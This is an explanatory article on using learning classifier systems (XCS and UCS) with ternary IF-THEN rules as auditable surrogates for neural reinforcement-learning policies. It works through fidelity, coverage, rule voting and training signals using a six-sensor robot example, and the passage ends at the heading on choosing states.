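# Can the IF-THEN rules of a learning classifier system stand in for a neural policy?

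## What is being proposed, and what would count as success?

A learning classifier system (LCS) is a machine-learning method that produces a set of IF-THEN rules. One process, usually an evolutionary search, proposes new rules, and another scores existing rules against rewards or known right answers. In the classic form, the IF part of a rule is a string of 0, 1 and #, where # means "either". The proposal is to train an LCS on a neural network's choices, then give the rules to a human auditor as an account of what the network does.

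### A robot with six sensors

Suppose a robot moves about a grid and has six sensors, each reading 0 or 1. In order, they detect a wall ahead, a wall to the left, a wall to the right, a charger in view, a low battery and a load on board. A state is one complete reading. For example, 100010 means there is a wall ahead, both sides are open, no charger is in view, the battery is low and there is no load. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible states. (Two squares of the grid can give the same reading, but the reading is the robot's only information.) At each step the robot takes one of four actions: drive forward, turn left, turn right or wait. It then receives a reward, a number the designer assigns to the outcome. In this example, the reward is 10 for the step that reaches the charger and −1 for every other step.

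The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that reaches the charger on its third step collects −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. If it arrives on the fifth step it collects about 3.1. A policy is a function that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so as to raise its expected return, and deep reinforcement learning stores the policy in a neural network.

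A modest network for this robot, with six inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and four outputs, has 4,868 adjustable numbers, mostly weights. A reader can't tell from a printout of these numbers when the robot turns left. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and commonly passes the sum on only if it is positive, so the effect of any one weight depends on many other weights and on the robot's current state. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) note in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* that access to a network's weights does not necessarily make the model more interpretable. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) makes the stronger claim that people generally cannot interpret the parameters in any meaningful way.

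If a robot has six binary sensors, an auditor can run the network on all 64 possible readings and record each action, so nobody needs a learned summary. With forty sensors, the same table would have about 1.1 trillion rows. The auditor can still run the network to check any single state, but mostly wants to know about many states at once, such as whether the robot ever drives away from a charger when its battery is low.

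### Rules as a surrogate

A rule with wildcards is a statement about many states at once. Consider

10##1# → turn left

In English, the rule is "if there is a wall ahead, no wall to the left and the battery is low, turn left", whatever the other three sensors read. The three wildcards make the rule apply to 2³ = 8 of the 64 readings. If the network turns left in seven of the eight and waits in the other, the rule is overgeneral: it is right for some of the readings it matches and wrong for others. Each rule also has stored statistics about how well it has done. In the LCS literature, the condition, action and statistics together are called a "classifier", and the full collection of rules is called a population.

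The population becomes a surrogate when it is fitted to a network. A surrogate is a simpler model that reproduces another model's choices in a form people can inspect. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, calls the complex model the "teacher" and says surrogates are attractive because a user can reason with the simple model directly and stop querying the complex one. Here the teacher is a frozen neural policy, one whose weights no longer change. The surrogate is global, so it should describe the policy across its whole range of states. Local methods such as LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single input, explain one decision at a time.

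A serious objection is that copying a neural policy may be unnecessary, since a classifier system can learn a task from rewards without a network. Zhou and colleagues report a growing consensus among researchers on explainable AI that one should build an interpretable model from the start wherever possible, because an approximation fitted afterwards can introduce errors and distort the logic it is meant to convey.

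Learning rules directly from rewards, without a network to copy, seems to often fall short. *Recent Advances in Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning (2024 to 2026)* (Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a test in which Steinberger and colleagues ran XCS, the best-known classifier system, on 51 problem instances from five reinforcement-learning benchmarks. XCS was competitive on the simpler problems and failed completely on two of the benchmarks. This result leaves open whether rules could describe a successful network on those two benchmarks, since finding a good policy from delayed rewards is a different problem from writing down one that has already been found.

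### Where classifier systems come from

John Holland, who also invented the genetic algorithm, introduced learning classifier systems in 1976. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) dates the first working version, CS-1, to 1978. Holland built it with Judith Reitman. Its rules already used conditions made of 0, 1 and #, and it solved a maze with seven locations and two actions. Holland's fuller design of 1980 proved complicated and hard to make perform well, and interest waned. Stewart Wilson then spent a decade simplifying it. His ANIMAT of 1985 steered a simulated creature that sensed the eight grid cells around it and learned its way to food, much like the six-sensor robot. Earlier systems mostly favoured rules that brought in a lot of reward, but XCS, introduced in 1995, favours rules that predict their payoff accurately, whether it is high or low.

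All of these are Michigan systems, which keep one population of single rules. The evolutionary search works on individual rules, and the whole population is the model. Pittsburgh systems, which go back to Stephen Smith's work in 1980, keep a collection of complete rule sets that compete, and the winning set is the model.

An auditor of a Pittsburgh system receives a single rule set that the search has evaluated as a whole, so its designers can penalise length directly. A Michigan system gives the auditor its entire population of rules, including ones that overlap or contradict each other, and someone has to prune them. Schönberner and colleagues still list large populations as an unsolved problem of the field, but they see promise in two-phase systems, which first evolve single rules as a Michigan system does and then search for a compact set among them.

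Their survey also shows that there is little direct evidence for this proposal. It covers 63 publications from March 2024 to February 2026, and the nearest case it describes is Exanna, a framework by Tzeng and colleagues for a simulated pandemic, in which one learner chooses the actions and an XCS produces rationales for them. The reported gains are in social experience, conflict resolution and flexibility. These outcomes for the simulated society don't show how often the rationales matched what the other learner was doing. Most of the evidence relevant to using ternary rules as a surrogate therefore comes from work on decision trees, rule lists and rules with other kinds of condition.

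### Three uses, three standards

People want surrogates for different reasons, and a set of rules can serve one purpose well and another badly.

In the first use, the network still makes the decisions and the rules explain them. Auditors need this kind of explanation, and regulation adds pressure to provide it. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for extracting rules from deep policies, cites Article 13 of the EU AI Act, under which the instructions for a high-risk system must cover the capabilities that help to explain its output. An explanation has to reproduce the network's mistakes. If the network drives a robot into a wall whenever it carries a load on a low battery, rules that steer around the wall are a bad explanation, however sensible they look.

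Those same rules would be an improvement for the second use, replacing the network, because the rules would then choose the actions and be judged by the return they produce.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows that a formula can match a neural network closely and still predict real outcomes much less accurately than the network does. He trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula captured 92% of the variance in those predictions but only 67% of the variance in actual costs, against 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear model fitted without the network. A formula fitted this way can also predict better than the network. On Californian house prices, one did so in the tenth of the data with the highest incomes, which the network had not trained on, although it matched the network no more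 closely there than on familiar data. Both results are for linear formulas making single predictions, and neither involves a policy.

When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested surrogates on nine control tasks, a smaller error in copying the teacher's actions did not always bring a higher reward. A policy's actions affect the states it encounters next, so small deviations compound, and after enough steps the surrogate is in situations that the teacher would never have reached. The rules in that study use linear inequalities and continuous actions where an LCS would use ternary strings, but deviations compound with either kind of rule.

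The third use is much less demanding, because the rules only have to point to cases worth testing. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) mined rules from policies that play Pac-Man and from others that drive on simulated highways. One Pac-Man rule sends the agent north if the nearest pellet is to the north, a particular ghost is to the west, and no wall blocks either direction. The game is roughly symmetrical, so a mirrored rule ought to hold for going south. The researchers generated such variants and forced the policy to obey them during play. Where the score went up, they had found a situation that the policy handled worse than its mirror image. They needed only a partial description of the policy, and they put accuracy ahead of breadth when mining rules. A misleading rule here wastes a test run, whereas in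 the first use it can give false assurance about a machine in service.

### Four tests

Fidelity is the share of states in which surrogate and teacher choose the same action. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses this definition, with the original policy as the ground truth. The disagreement rate is one minus fidelity. A fidelity score means little without knowing which states were included and how much each one counted. If a robot encounters only ten of its 64 possible readings most of the time, fidelity over the readings it encounters can be quite different from fidelity over all 64.

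Coverage is the share of states, again under a stated distribution, that match at least one adequately tested rule. Testing matters because wildcards let a rule match states that never appeared in the training data. For example, the rule 10##1# matches eight readings. If the training data contained only two of them, the rule is a guess about the other six, but its text doesn't show which ones were tested. Anyone reporting coverage has to state how many comparisons make a rule "adequately tested". Tappler and colleagues use "coverage" more narrowly, for how often a single rule triggers.

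Readability is usually measured by counting. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) singles out the number of rules and the number of conditions in each rule, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count parameters. Counts are easy to compute and compare, but they measure a reader's understanding only indirectly. A more direct measure would be whether someone who has read the rules can correctly predict what the system will do in a state they have not seen before. Asking people how much they trust the rules measures something different, since people can trust a rule they have misread.

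The fourth test is whether checking the rules tells the auditor anything about the teacher network. Suppose the auditor wants to know that the robot never drives forward into a wall. The auditor can quickly check the rules for any with the action "forward" whose first character is 1 or #. If there are none, and at least one rule matches each reading that shows a wall ahead, the surrogate never drives into a wall. The network still might, in any state where it disagrees with the rules. A fidelity of 99% means that they disagree in one state in a hundred, under whatever weighting the score used. In those states, the auditor knows only that the network does something other than what the rules prescribe.

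*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from equality throughout the domain, and notes that there are positions in between. *NN2Rules* (2022) is at the strict end. It decomposes a network completely into a list of rules that agrees with the network on every input by construction, so checking the list also checks the network. It can also produce a shorter list from a subset of the rules, which is easier to read but no longer agrees with the network on every input.

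How much the fourth test matters depends on how the rules are used. If they replace the network, the test is unnecessary, because the auditor has checked the rules that choose the actions. If they are used to find test cases, it hardly matters, because each suspected problem is then tried on the real policy. If the network still chooses the actions, the auditor needs some answer to the fourth test and also needs the rules to pass the other three.

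## How does a population of ternary rules learn and choose an action?

An auditor who receives a list of rules also needs to know how the system uses them to choose an action. Several rules usually match the same state, and they may have different actions, so the system needs a way to combine them. XCS is the natural example because it judges rules by their accuracy, which Bull regards as the mark of modern classifier systems. Standard accounts describe XCS learning from rewards rather than by copying a neural network.

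### From a state to an action

Each XCS rule has a condition, an action and three main numbers. The prediction p estimates the payoff the system will get if it takes the rule's action in a state that matches the condition. The error ε is a running average of how far the prediction has been from the payoff. The fitness F measures how accurate the rule is compared with other rules that have the same action and match the same states.

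Wilson's 1995 paper, *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy*, illustrates a single decision with a four-bit input and four actions, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Monash University's *Learning Classifiers* (2013), a set of lecture notes, reproduces the figure. The input is 0011 and the population includes these six rules:

| Rule | Prediction p | Error ε | Fitness F | Matches 0011? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #011 → 01 | 43 | 0.01 | 99 | yes |
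| 11## → 00 | 32 | 0.13 | 9 | no |
| #0## → 11 | 14 | 0.05 | 52 | yes |
| 001# → 01 | 27 | 0.24 | 3 | yes |
| #0#1 → 11 | 18 | 0.02 | 92 | yes |
| 1#01 → 10 | 24 | 0.17 | 15 | no |

XCS compares the input with every rule's condition. Two rules require a 1 in the first position, so they don't match. The other four form the match set, [M].

XCS then gives each action a score, which is the average prediction of the matching rules for that action, with fitness as the weight:

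P(a) = Σ Fⱼpⱼ / Σ Fⱼ, summing over the rules j in [M] whose action is a

For action 01, the weighted score is (99 × 43 + 3 × 27) / (99 + 3) = 4338 / 102, or about 42.5. For action 11, it is (52 × 14 + 92 × 18) / (52 + 92) = 2384 / 144, or about 16.6. A plain average would give 01 a score of 35. The weighted score is close to 43 because the rule that predicts 27 has been unreliable and so has only 3% of the weight.

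The scores together are called the prediction array. Actions 00 and 10 have no matching rule, so their entries are nil. Nil means there is no estimate, which is different from an estimate of zero, so either action might be the best.

During training, XCS sometimes takes the action with the highest score and sometimes picks at random, usually with equal probability. The random choices give it experience of actions that look bad. After training, a designer who wants a fixed policy can make the system always take the highest-scoring action, which in this example is 01. The two matching rules with this action, #011 → 01 and 001# → 01, form the action set, or [A].

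### Updating the rules

The system takes the action and receives a reward. If the task consists of single, separate decisions, the payoff P is simply that reward. If more steps follow, the payoff also includes the discounted value of the next state:

P = r + γ max P(a)

where the maximum is the highest score in the next state's prediction array. XCS therefore waits one step and then updates the previous action set. Suppose the robot with six sensors moves, receives −1, and finds that the best score for its new reading is 8. With γ = 0.9 the payoff is −1 + 7.2 = 6.2, which is the return of a robot that reaches the charger on its third step. This is a form of Q-learning, a standard method for estimating how much each action is worth in each state.

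Each rule in the action set then gets a new error and a new prediction:

ε ← ε + β(|P − p| − ε)

p ← p + β(P − p)

The learning rate β controls how far one payoff moves the estimates. If action 01 in Wilson's example brought a payoff of 50 and β were 0.2, the prediction of 43 would rise to 44.4 and the prediction of 27 to 31.6. XCS uses plain averages for a new rule's first few updates, so the arbitrary starting values soon stop mattering.

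To update fitness, XCS converts each rule's error into an accuracy κ. *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems* (2015) gives the later standard formula:

κ = 1 if ε ≤ ε₀, and otherwise κ = 0.1(ε/ε₀)^−ν

The threshold ε₀ is the error that the designer will tolerate. The exponent ν, which sets how steeply accuracy falls beyond it, is typically 5, according to Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown (2011), in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*. XCS then divides each rule's accuracy by the total for the action set and moves the rule's fitness towards the result:

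κ′ = κ / Σκ

F ← F + β(κ′ − F)

Suppose payoffs are either 0 or 1000, ε₀ is 10, and an action set contains two rules with errors of 5 and 20. Their accuracies are 1 and 0.1 × 2⁻⁵, or about 0.003, so nearly all the fitness goes to the rule with the smaller error. An average error of 2% of the payoff range is enough to ruin a rule if a better one applies in the same place. (The fitness values in Wilson's figure are on a larger scale, which makes no difference to a weighted average.)

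Wilson's 1995 version used a different accuracy function. Kovacs and colleagues trace its history, partly from correspondence with him. He began with a step function that gave every rule above the threshold the same low accuracy. It gave the evolutionary search little guidance on how to improve inaccurate rules, so he replaced it before publication with an exponential:

κ = exp[(ln a)(ε − ε₀)/ε₀] for ε > ε₀

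where a, a constant between 0 and 1, is the accuracy of a rule whose error is twice the threshold. By mid-1998 he had switched to the power function. In long tasks the early steps have small payoffs because of discounting, so their errors are small too, and the exponential hardly separates two small errors even if one is double the other. With a = 0.1 and a threshold of 10, doubling an error from 12 to 24 divides the accuracy by about 16, while doubling it from 100 to 200 divides it by ten billion. Under the power function with ν = 5, doubling any error above the threshold divides the accuracy by 32.

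### Where the rules come from

XCS can start with no rules and create them as states arrive, a process called covering. A covering rule copies the current input and replaces some bits with wildcards at random. In the version that Bull describes, covering happens when no rule matches the input. The code in Brownlee's *Learning Classifier System*, based on the later standard version in Butz and Wilson's *An algorithmic description of XCS* (2002), creates a rule for every action that the match set lacks. For the input 0011, this would fill the two nil entries, perhaps with 0#11 → 00 and 00#1 → 10. These rules are guesses with placeholder predictions, and only later payoffs can show whether they are any good. Covering is part of training, and what a finished population should do in a state it has no rule for is a separate problem.

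The proportion of wildcards matters more as inputs get longer. Brownlee's code turns each bit into a wildcard with probability one third. A rule made this way matches a random six-bit state with probability (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. With forty bits the chance is about one in 11 million, so almost every new state would need new rules, and these would push out older ones before XCS had tested them. Using more wildcards avoids this, but if nearly all the early rules are badly overgeneral, differences in accuracy do little to guide the search. Bull credits Butz and colleagues with identifying this conflict.

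A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, searches for better rules than those covering creates. It runs in an action set when the average time since the set's rules were last in a search is long enough. It picks two parents, favouring fitter ones, mixes their conditions position by position (crossover) and occasionally changes a character (mutation). The parents #011 → 01 and 001# → 01 could produce #01# → 01 and 0011 → 01. Both parents match the input 0011, so both children do too. The child #01# covers four inputs where each parent covers two, and XCS can test whether the wider rule is still accurate. The parents stay in the population. In Brownlee's code, a child of crossover starts with the parents' average prediction, here 35, but only a tenth of their average fitness, so an untested rule has little influence on decisions.

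Wilson ran this search in the match set in 1995 and moved it to the action set in 1998. Bull explains that the move further reduces unsuitable pairings, since a generalisation that works for one action may not work for another. Rules that apply in the same situation form a niche, and searching within niches keeps XCS from crossing a rule about walls with an unrelated one about chargers.

If a child is identical to an existing rule, XCS adds one to that rule's numerosity, the number of copies it represents. The designer's limit on population size applies to the total number of copies, so a population with a limit of 200 may contain far fewer distinct rules. In the fitness update, XCS multiplies each rule's accuracy by its numerosity before working out the shares.

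When the total number of copies exceeds the limit, XCS deletes one from the whole population. In Brownlee's code, a rule's chance of losing a copy is proportional to its numerosity and to the average size of the action sets it has belonged to. The chance rises if the rule has had more than 20 updates and its fitness per copy is below a tenth of the population average. Because rules in crowded niches are more likely to lose copies, a rule that is nearly alone in covering a rare situation has some protection.

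Subsumption is another way of removing rules. *Efficient Use of heuristics for accelerating XCS-based Policy Learning in Markov Games* (2020) gives the usual requirement that a rule must have an error below ε₀ and enough experience before it can absorb others. The rules it absorbs must have the same action and a narrower condition. XCS can check for this when the genetic algorithm produces a child and again after updating an action set. If #01# → 01 proved accurate, it could absorb both of its parents. If there were one copy of each of the three rules, a single entry with numerosity 3 would remain.

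That is convenient for a reader, but "experience" is the number of times a rule has been updated, regardless of how many different states the updates came from. Kovacs and colleagues set the threshold at 20 in their experiments with a related system. With that threshold, 21 updates in the state 0011 alone would give #01# → 01 enough experience to absorb narrower rules, even though the rule also applies to 1010, where XCS might never have tried it.

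### Why accurate rules become general

Holland's 1980 design gave each rule a single strength, roughly the payoff it tended to bring. Strength determined both which rules controlled the system and which became parents. Most of its successors worked the same way, up to ZCS, the simplified system Wilson published a year before XCS.

As an example of what can go wrong, suppose the robot meets two low-battery readings equally often in training. In the first, 000110, the charger is straight ahead, and driving forward earns 10. In the second, 100010, a wall is ahead, and turning left begins a five-step route to the charger and is worth about 3.1. Driving into the wall wastes a step, so it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3.1, or about 1.8.

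The rule #00#10 → drive forward matches both readings and has an average payoff of 5.9. The correct rule for the second reading, 100010 → turn left, averages 3.1. A system that chooses actions by strength will therefore drive into the wall, and its genetic algorithm will favour the overgeneral rule. Holland's system reduced this advantage by multiplying strength by the share of positions without wildcards, but the overgeneral rule still scores higher, at 3.9 to 3.1.

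Tim Kovacs calls such rules strong overgenerals. In *Strength or Accuracy?* he describes them as a major problem for strength-based systems and shows that they depend on biased reward functions, under which a correct action earns a larger reward in some states than in others. If every correct action earned a reward of 10 and every wrong one earned nothing, the rule for driving forward would average 5 and lose to the correct rule, which would average 10. But he also shows that the action values in any non-trivial task with several steps are biased in this way. For the robot, discounting causes the bias, since the right action is worth less the further away the charger is. His *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* works out the minimal conditions under which these rules can arise.

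XCS evaluates the same rule by its error. The rule's prediction settles near 5.9 and is wrong by about 4.1 every time. If ε₀ is 0.1, its accuracy is 0.1 × 41⁻⁵, less than one billionth. Narrower rules for the same action then displace it: 000110 → drive forward, which correctly predicts 10, and 100010 → drive forward, which correctly predicts 1.8. Once these dominate, the scores for the second reading are about 3.1 for turning left and 1.8 for driving forward, so the robot turns left.

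The pressure toward general rules comes from how often a rule gets the chance to reproduce. A penalty on error is not enough by itself, because a population of 256 fully specified rules, one for each pairing of the robot's 64 readings with its four actions, could be perfectly accurate. Kovacs and colleagues point out that the fitness formula of UCS, a supervised relative of XCS, has no term for generality, and the same is true of XCS.

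Suppose that 10##1# → turn left and 100010 → turn left are equally accurate. Every action set that contains the narrow rule also contains the wide one, and the two gain fitness there at the same rate. The wide rule also joins the action sets for up to seven other readings, so the genetic algorithm has more opportunities to copy it. Deletion acts on the whole population, so over time the wide rule's copies displace the narrow one's. Wilson called this his generalization hypothesis. A rule can gain from an extra wildcard as long as its error stays within the threshold, but its fitness collapses if the error exceeds it.

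Butz and colleagues analysed the effect in 2004, and Bull reports their formula. Specificity s is the share of positions in a condition that are not wildcards. If the population has average specificity s([P]), the average in an action set is approximately

s([A]) = s([P]) / (2 − s([P]))

Rules with many wildcards are over-represented among those that match an input, because a specified position fits only half of all random inputs and a wildcard fits all of them. If two thirds of the positions in the population are specified, only half are specified in a typical action set. Parents therefore tend to be more general than the population they come from. Random mutation counteracts this by adding specified positions whenever they make up less than two thirds of a condition. An equation combining the two effects predicted the share of specified positions well on simple problems such as random Boolean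 functions.

These pressures favour compact, accurate rules without guaranteeing them. They also depend on the states that occur in training. A wildcard that only extends a rule to states the system never meets gives the rule no extra chances to reproduce, but doesn't reduce its accuracy. Strength-based fitness can also work well. Bull notes that ZCS can perform optimally on several well-known test problems, although it is sensitive to its settings, and that it has outperformed XCS in some noisy tasks. Noise causes problems for XCS because an action whose payoff varies at random gives even a fully specified rule a large error, and the accuracy formula treats this error the same as error from overgenerality.

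### Accurate rules for bad actions

In XCS, "IF c THEN a" means that if condition c holds and the system takes action a, the payoff will be about p. The rule 100010 → drive forward stays in the robot's population because its predicted payoff of 1.8 is accurate, even though driving forward is a bad move in that situation. A printout of the rules without their predictions would not show which moves are good and which are bad.

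XCS aims for a complete map, with accurate predictions for every action in every state. In the six-bit multiplexer, a standard test problem, the first two bits select one of the remaining four, and the correct answer is the value of the selected bit. Address 00 selects the third bit, so the rule 000### → 0 is always right. With a reward of 1000 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this rule's prediction is 1000. XCS also tries to keep 000### → 1, with a prediction of 0. Eight such conditions, for four addresses and two bit values, cover all 64 inputs without overlapping. A complete map needs a rule for both actions under each condition, so it takes 16 rules, half of which always give the wrong answer.

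Fitness doesn't separate the two halves, because a rule that is always wrong can still predict its payoff perfectly. A rule that is right for seven of the eight states it matches has much lower fitness. If those states are equally common, its prediction settles near 875 and its error near 219, and with ε₀ = 10 its accuracy is about 0.00000002. An auditor who sorts an XCS population by fitness may therefore find rules that always fail near the top and rules that are usually right near the bottom. Even in Wilson's small example, the second and third fittest rules are both for action 11, which XCS rejects.

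A best-action map keeps only rules for the actions that the system should take. UCS learns this kind of map through supervised training, in which it is given the correct answer for each input. A rule's accuracy is the share of its matching inputs that it answers correctly, and its fitness is that accuracy raised to the power ν. The genetic algorithm runs among the matching rules that have the correct answer. Bull reports that UCS learned faster than XCS on several benchmarks, partly because it had less to represent. XCS did better on a few real-world data sets, and its complete map can help when the task changes over time.

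A rule "IF c THEN a" in a UCS population can be read as a recommendation that may be wrong. UCS computes a rule's fitness by raising its accuracy to a power, usually 10, so a rule that is right seven times in eight has a fitness of about 0.26 and still has some influence. A lower exponent penalizes inaccurate rules less, and the results can be poor. Kovacs and colleagues cite an earlier test on the eleven-bit multiplexer in which UCS with an exponent of 5 never improved on its initial random performance, while with exponents of 10 and above it reached 100% on the training set.

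### The choice is a vote

*XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (2020) describes XCS's choice of action as collective decision making. The vote can be one-sided, as in Wilson's example, where removing either rule for action 01 leaves it with a score of 43 or 27, still above action 11's 16.6. A full explanation of why XCS chose 01 must still include the rules for action 11, because XCS compared the two actions' scores.

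In other cases, no single rule reliably shows which action the robot will choose. Suppose three rules match the robot's reading. Two are for turning left, one predicting 900 with a fitness of 0.2 and the other predicting 300 with a fitness of 0.6. The third is for waiting and predicts 500 with a fitness of 0.5. Turning left scores (0.2 × 900 + 0.6 × 300) / 0.8 = 450 and waiting scores 500, so the robot waits, even though the rule with the highest prediction and the rule with the highest fitness are both for turning left.

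An auditor also needs to know which voting formula the system uses, because the same rules can produce different policies under different formulas. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) describes a supervised system that ignores rules with too little experience. Each remaining rule adds its fitness, multiplied by its numerosity and by how well it matches the input, to the total for its answer, and the answer with the largest total wins. Applied to Wilson's four matching rules, with one copy of each and equally good matches, this formula would choose action 11 by 144 to 102, where XCS chooses 01. This is only an illustration, since the formulas aren't interchangeable: fitness measures correct answers in the supervised system and accurate predictions in XCS.

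Designers can make the vote more decisive by raising the exponent ν. Kovacs and colleagues show that in UCS this shrinks the influence of less accurate rules until, in the limit, the decision is a majority vote among perfect ones. With any finite exponent, imperfect rules still count, and deleting one can unexpectedly change the chosen action. For example, removing the rule that predicts 300 for turning left from the robot's population would raise the score for turning left from 450 to 900, and the robot would turn left instead of waiting.

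## How would the rules be trained to copy a neural policy?

To get rules that describe a network, an auditor would freeze the network, choose some states, record the network's action in each, train a classifier system on these state-action pairs, and test the rules on states not used in training. Researchers have used all of these steps, but apparently not with ternary rules and a deep policy. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the closest pipeline. It freezes a network trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and turns the network's actions into an ordered list of logical clauses. A greedy search builds the list, without evolution or voting among rules. Most of the other evidence on training comes from decision trees.

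### Copying the network instead of learning the task

If an XCS learns the robot's task from rewards, the auditor gets a new policy but still has no description of the network's. *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Bishop, Gallagher and Browne, 2023) explains that XCS trained this way approximates the best achievable value of each action. It then takes the action with the highest value, without using the network at any point. The two policies may agree in many states because both get the robot to its charger, but there is no reason to expect the rules to share the network's flaws.

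Copying is also easier than learning from rewards. When XCS learns from rewards, the payoff for one step includes the best prediction for the next state. On a five-step route to the charger, the estimate for the first step can't settle until the other four have, and meanwhile the genetic algorithm is changing the rules behind all of them. Bishop and colleagues note that sparse rewards and long chains of actions can make learning difficult for XCS. Butz, Goldberg and Lanzi made learning more stable and reliable on hard problems of this kind by changing how XCS updates its predictions (*Gradient-Based Learning Updates Improve XCS Performance in Multistep Problems*).

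When the rules are trained to copy a network, each query is a single-step problem. The system receives a state, tries an action and immediately gets a payoff based on whether the network would choose that action. The payoff doesn't depend on what happens next, so the term γ max P(a) drops out of the update. The network's training has already accounted for delayed rewards.

If the rules are meant to explain the network, the auditor also has to avoid using rewards after the fitting. Garrido-Merchán's pipeline has a final stage that edits the rules and keeps an edit only if it raises the return. He tested it on a puzzle with a key and a locked door, using teacher networks whose training he had capped, and the edited rules got a higher return than the teacher in all 15 repetitions. That is a good result if the rules will replace the network, but they can only outperform it by acting differently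 from it, so this stage makes them a worse description of the network.

### What counts as the teacher's answer

Suppose the robot's network outputs both a probability and an estimated value for each action. For the reading 100010 (a wall ahead, both sides open, low battery), a single query could give the following:

| | Drive forward | Turn left | Turn right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
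| Teacher's value estimate | 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Fixed payoff for matching | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised label | – | correct | – | – |

The last two rows use the teacher's most probable action as its answer. Garrido-Merchán does the same, breaking exact ties with a fixed order of actions so that each state has one answer. This simplification loses nothing if the deployed robot always takes its most probable action. If the robot samples actions according to their probabilities, it turns right almost half the time in this situation, but the rules give only a left turn. The rules could then agree with the simplified teacher in every state and still misdescribe the deployed robot. Garrido-Merchán points out that the simplified teacher may also get more or less reward than the real one, because the most probable action isn't necessarily the most valuable.

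The auditor could instead draw a random action from the teacher at every query, but this makes the payoffs noisy, and XCS treats noise as a sign of overgenerality. With payoffs of 1000 and 0, the rule 100010 → turn left would have a prediction of about 520 and an error of about 500. Noise also affects supervised systems. When Kovacs and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels in the eleven-bit multiplexer, their system learned less well, and raising the exponent ν above its usual value of 10 didn't help. They suggest this may be because their noise was uniform and affected all the rules.

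### Three training signals

With a fixed payoff, XCS receives 1000 for an action that matches the teacher's and 0 for any other. The teacher's answer therefore determines the payoff of all four actions, so one query is enough to update the rules for all of them. When learning from rewards, XCS receives only the payoff of the action taken. The standard update can use the teacher's payoffs without modification. Schönberner and colleagues summarise a recent reformulation of XCS by Lanzi and Loiacono in which the learning step is a function, Update(s, a, P), that takes a state, an action and a payoff from any source.

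A prediction of 1000 then means that the network takes the rule's action in the states the rule matches, and a prediction of 0 means that it doesn't. Rules that predict 0 are useful for auditing. If 1##### → drive forward has a prediction of 0 and no error, then the network did not choose to drive into a wall in any of the states XCS tried, which is close to what an auditor wants to know. However, a complete map needs a bigger population. The fixed payoff also discards the teacher's ranking of the other actions, so in the table turning right scores the same as driving into the wall.

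UCS, which Bernadó-Mansilla and Garrell-Guiu (2003) introduced in *Accuracy-Based Learning Classifier Systems*, suits this task because it learns from supervised labels. The teacher's action is the correct answer for each training state, so a rule's accuracy is the share of its matching states in which it agrees with the teacher. A rule's fitness is its accuracy raised to the power ν, multiplied by 0.01 until the rule has matched ten inputs. To choose an action, UCS averages the fitness of the matching rules for each action and takes the highest average. Kovacs and colleagues give an example in which two rules with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 support one action and a rule with an accuracy of 0.8 supports another. The single rule wins if ν is 5 or less, and the pair wins if ν is 6 or more, so an auditor needs to know the value of ν as well as the voting formula.

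UCS is the most direct way to learn which action the network takes in each state, and its rules are the easiest to read as recommendations. However, it lacks the explicit negative rules that XCS has, and it treats a near-tie between actions as a clear decision, which can cause problems. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a 20-by-20 grid in which an agent walks to the top right corner around a patch of mud. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. If the training data give one of the two at random, neighbouring cells get different labels, and a rule learner has to fit rules to these random differences.

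Coppens and colleagues label each state with a set of acceptable actions and count a rule as correct if its action is in the set. The learner can then choose among these actions, so it needs fewer rules. They added this to CN2, a rule miner that builds rules one at a time, but UCS could use the same test when it counts correct answers. Whether this suits an auditor depends on the purpose, because the set "up or right" may accurately describe what would be good to do but poorly describe a network that always goes up. The designer also has to decide how close two actions must be to count as equally good. Coppens and colleagues use the teacher's probabilities, which works for their teacher because its training algorithm gives similar probabilities to actions of similar quality. Other networks may not do this.

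Regression uses the teacher's values or probabilities as payoffs. It keeps the near-tie in the table visible, and it can represent a random policy without sampling noise, since the payoff for turning left is 0.52 every time. But the rules then have to predict more than the choice of action. Suppose the network turns left in three readings and values the move at 6.2, 4.6 and 3.1. With a fixed payoff, one rule for turning left could cover all three with no error. With values as payoffs and the readings equally common, the same rule would have an average error of about 1.0. If the error threshold ε₀ is 0.1, its accuracy is below one millionth, and XCS will favour three narrower rules that all have the same action.

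Low regression error doesn't guarantee the right action either. Predictions of 3.04 for turning left and 3.06 for turning right are both within 0.1 of the table's values, but they reverse the choice. Some teachers also have no action values to copy. Networks trained by policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, may supply only those probabilities.

UCS labels or fixed payoffs seem the better starting point for auditing a network that always takes its most probable action. Regression on probabilities makes more sense if the deployed policy samples its actions and the auditor cares how random they are.

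### Choosing the states

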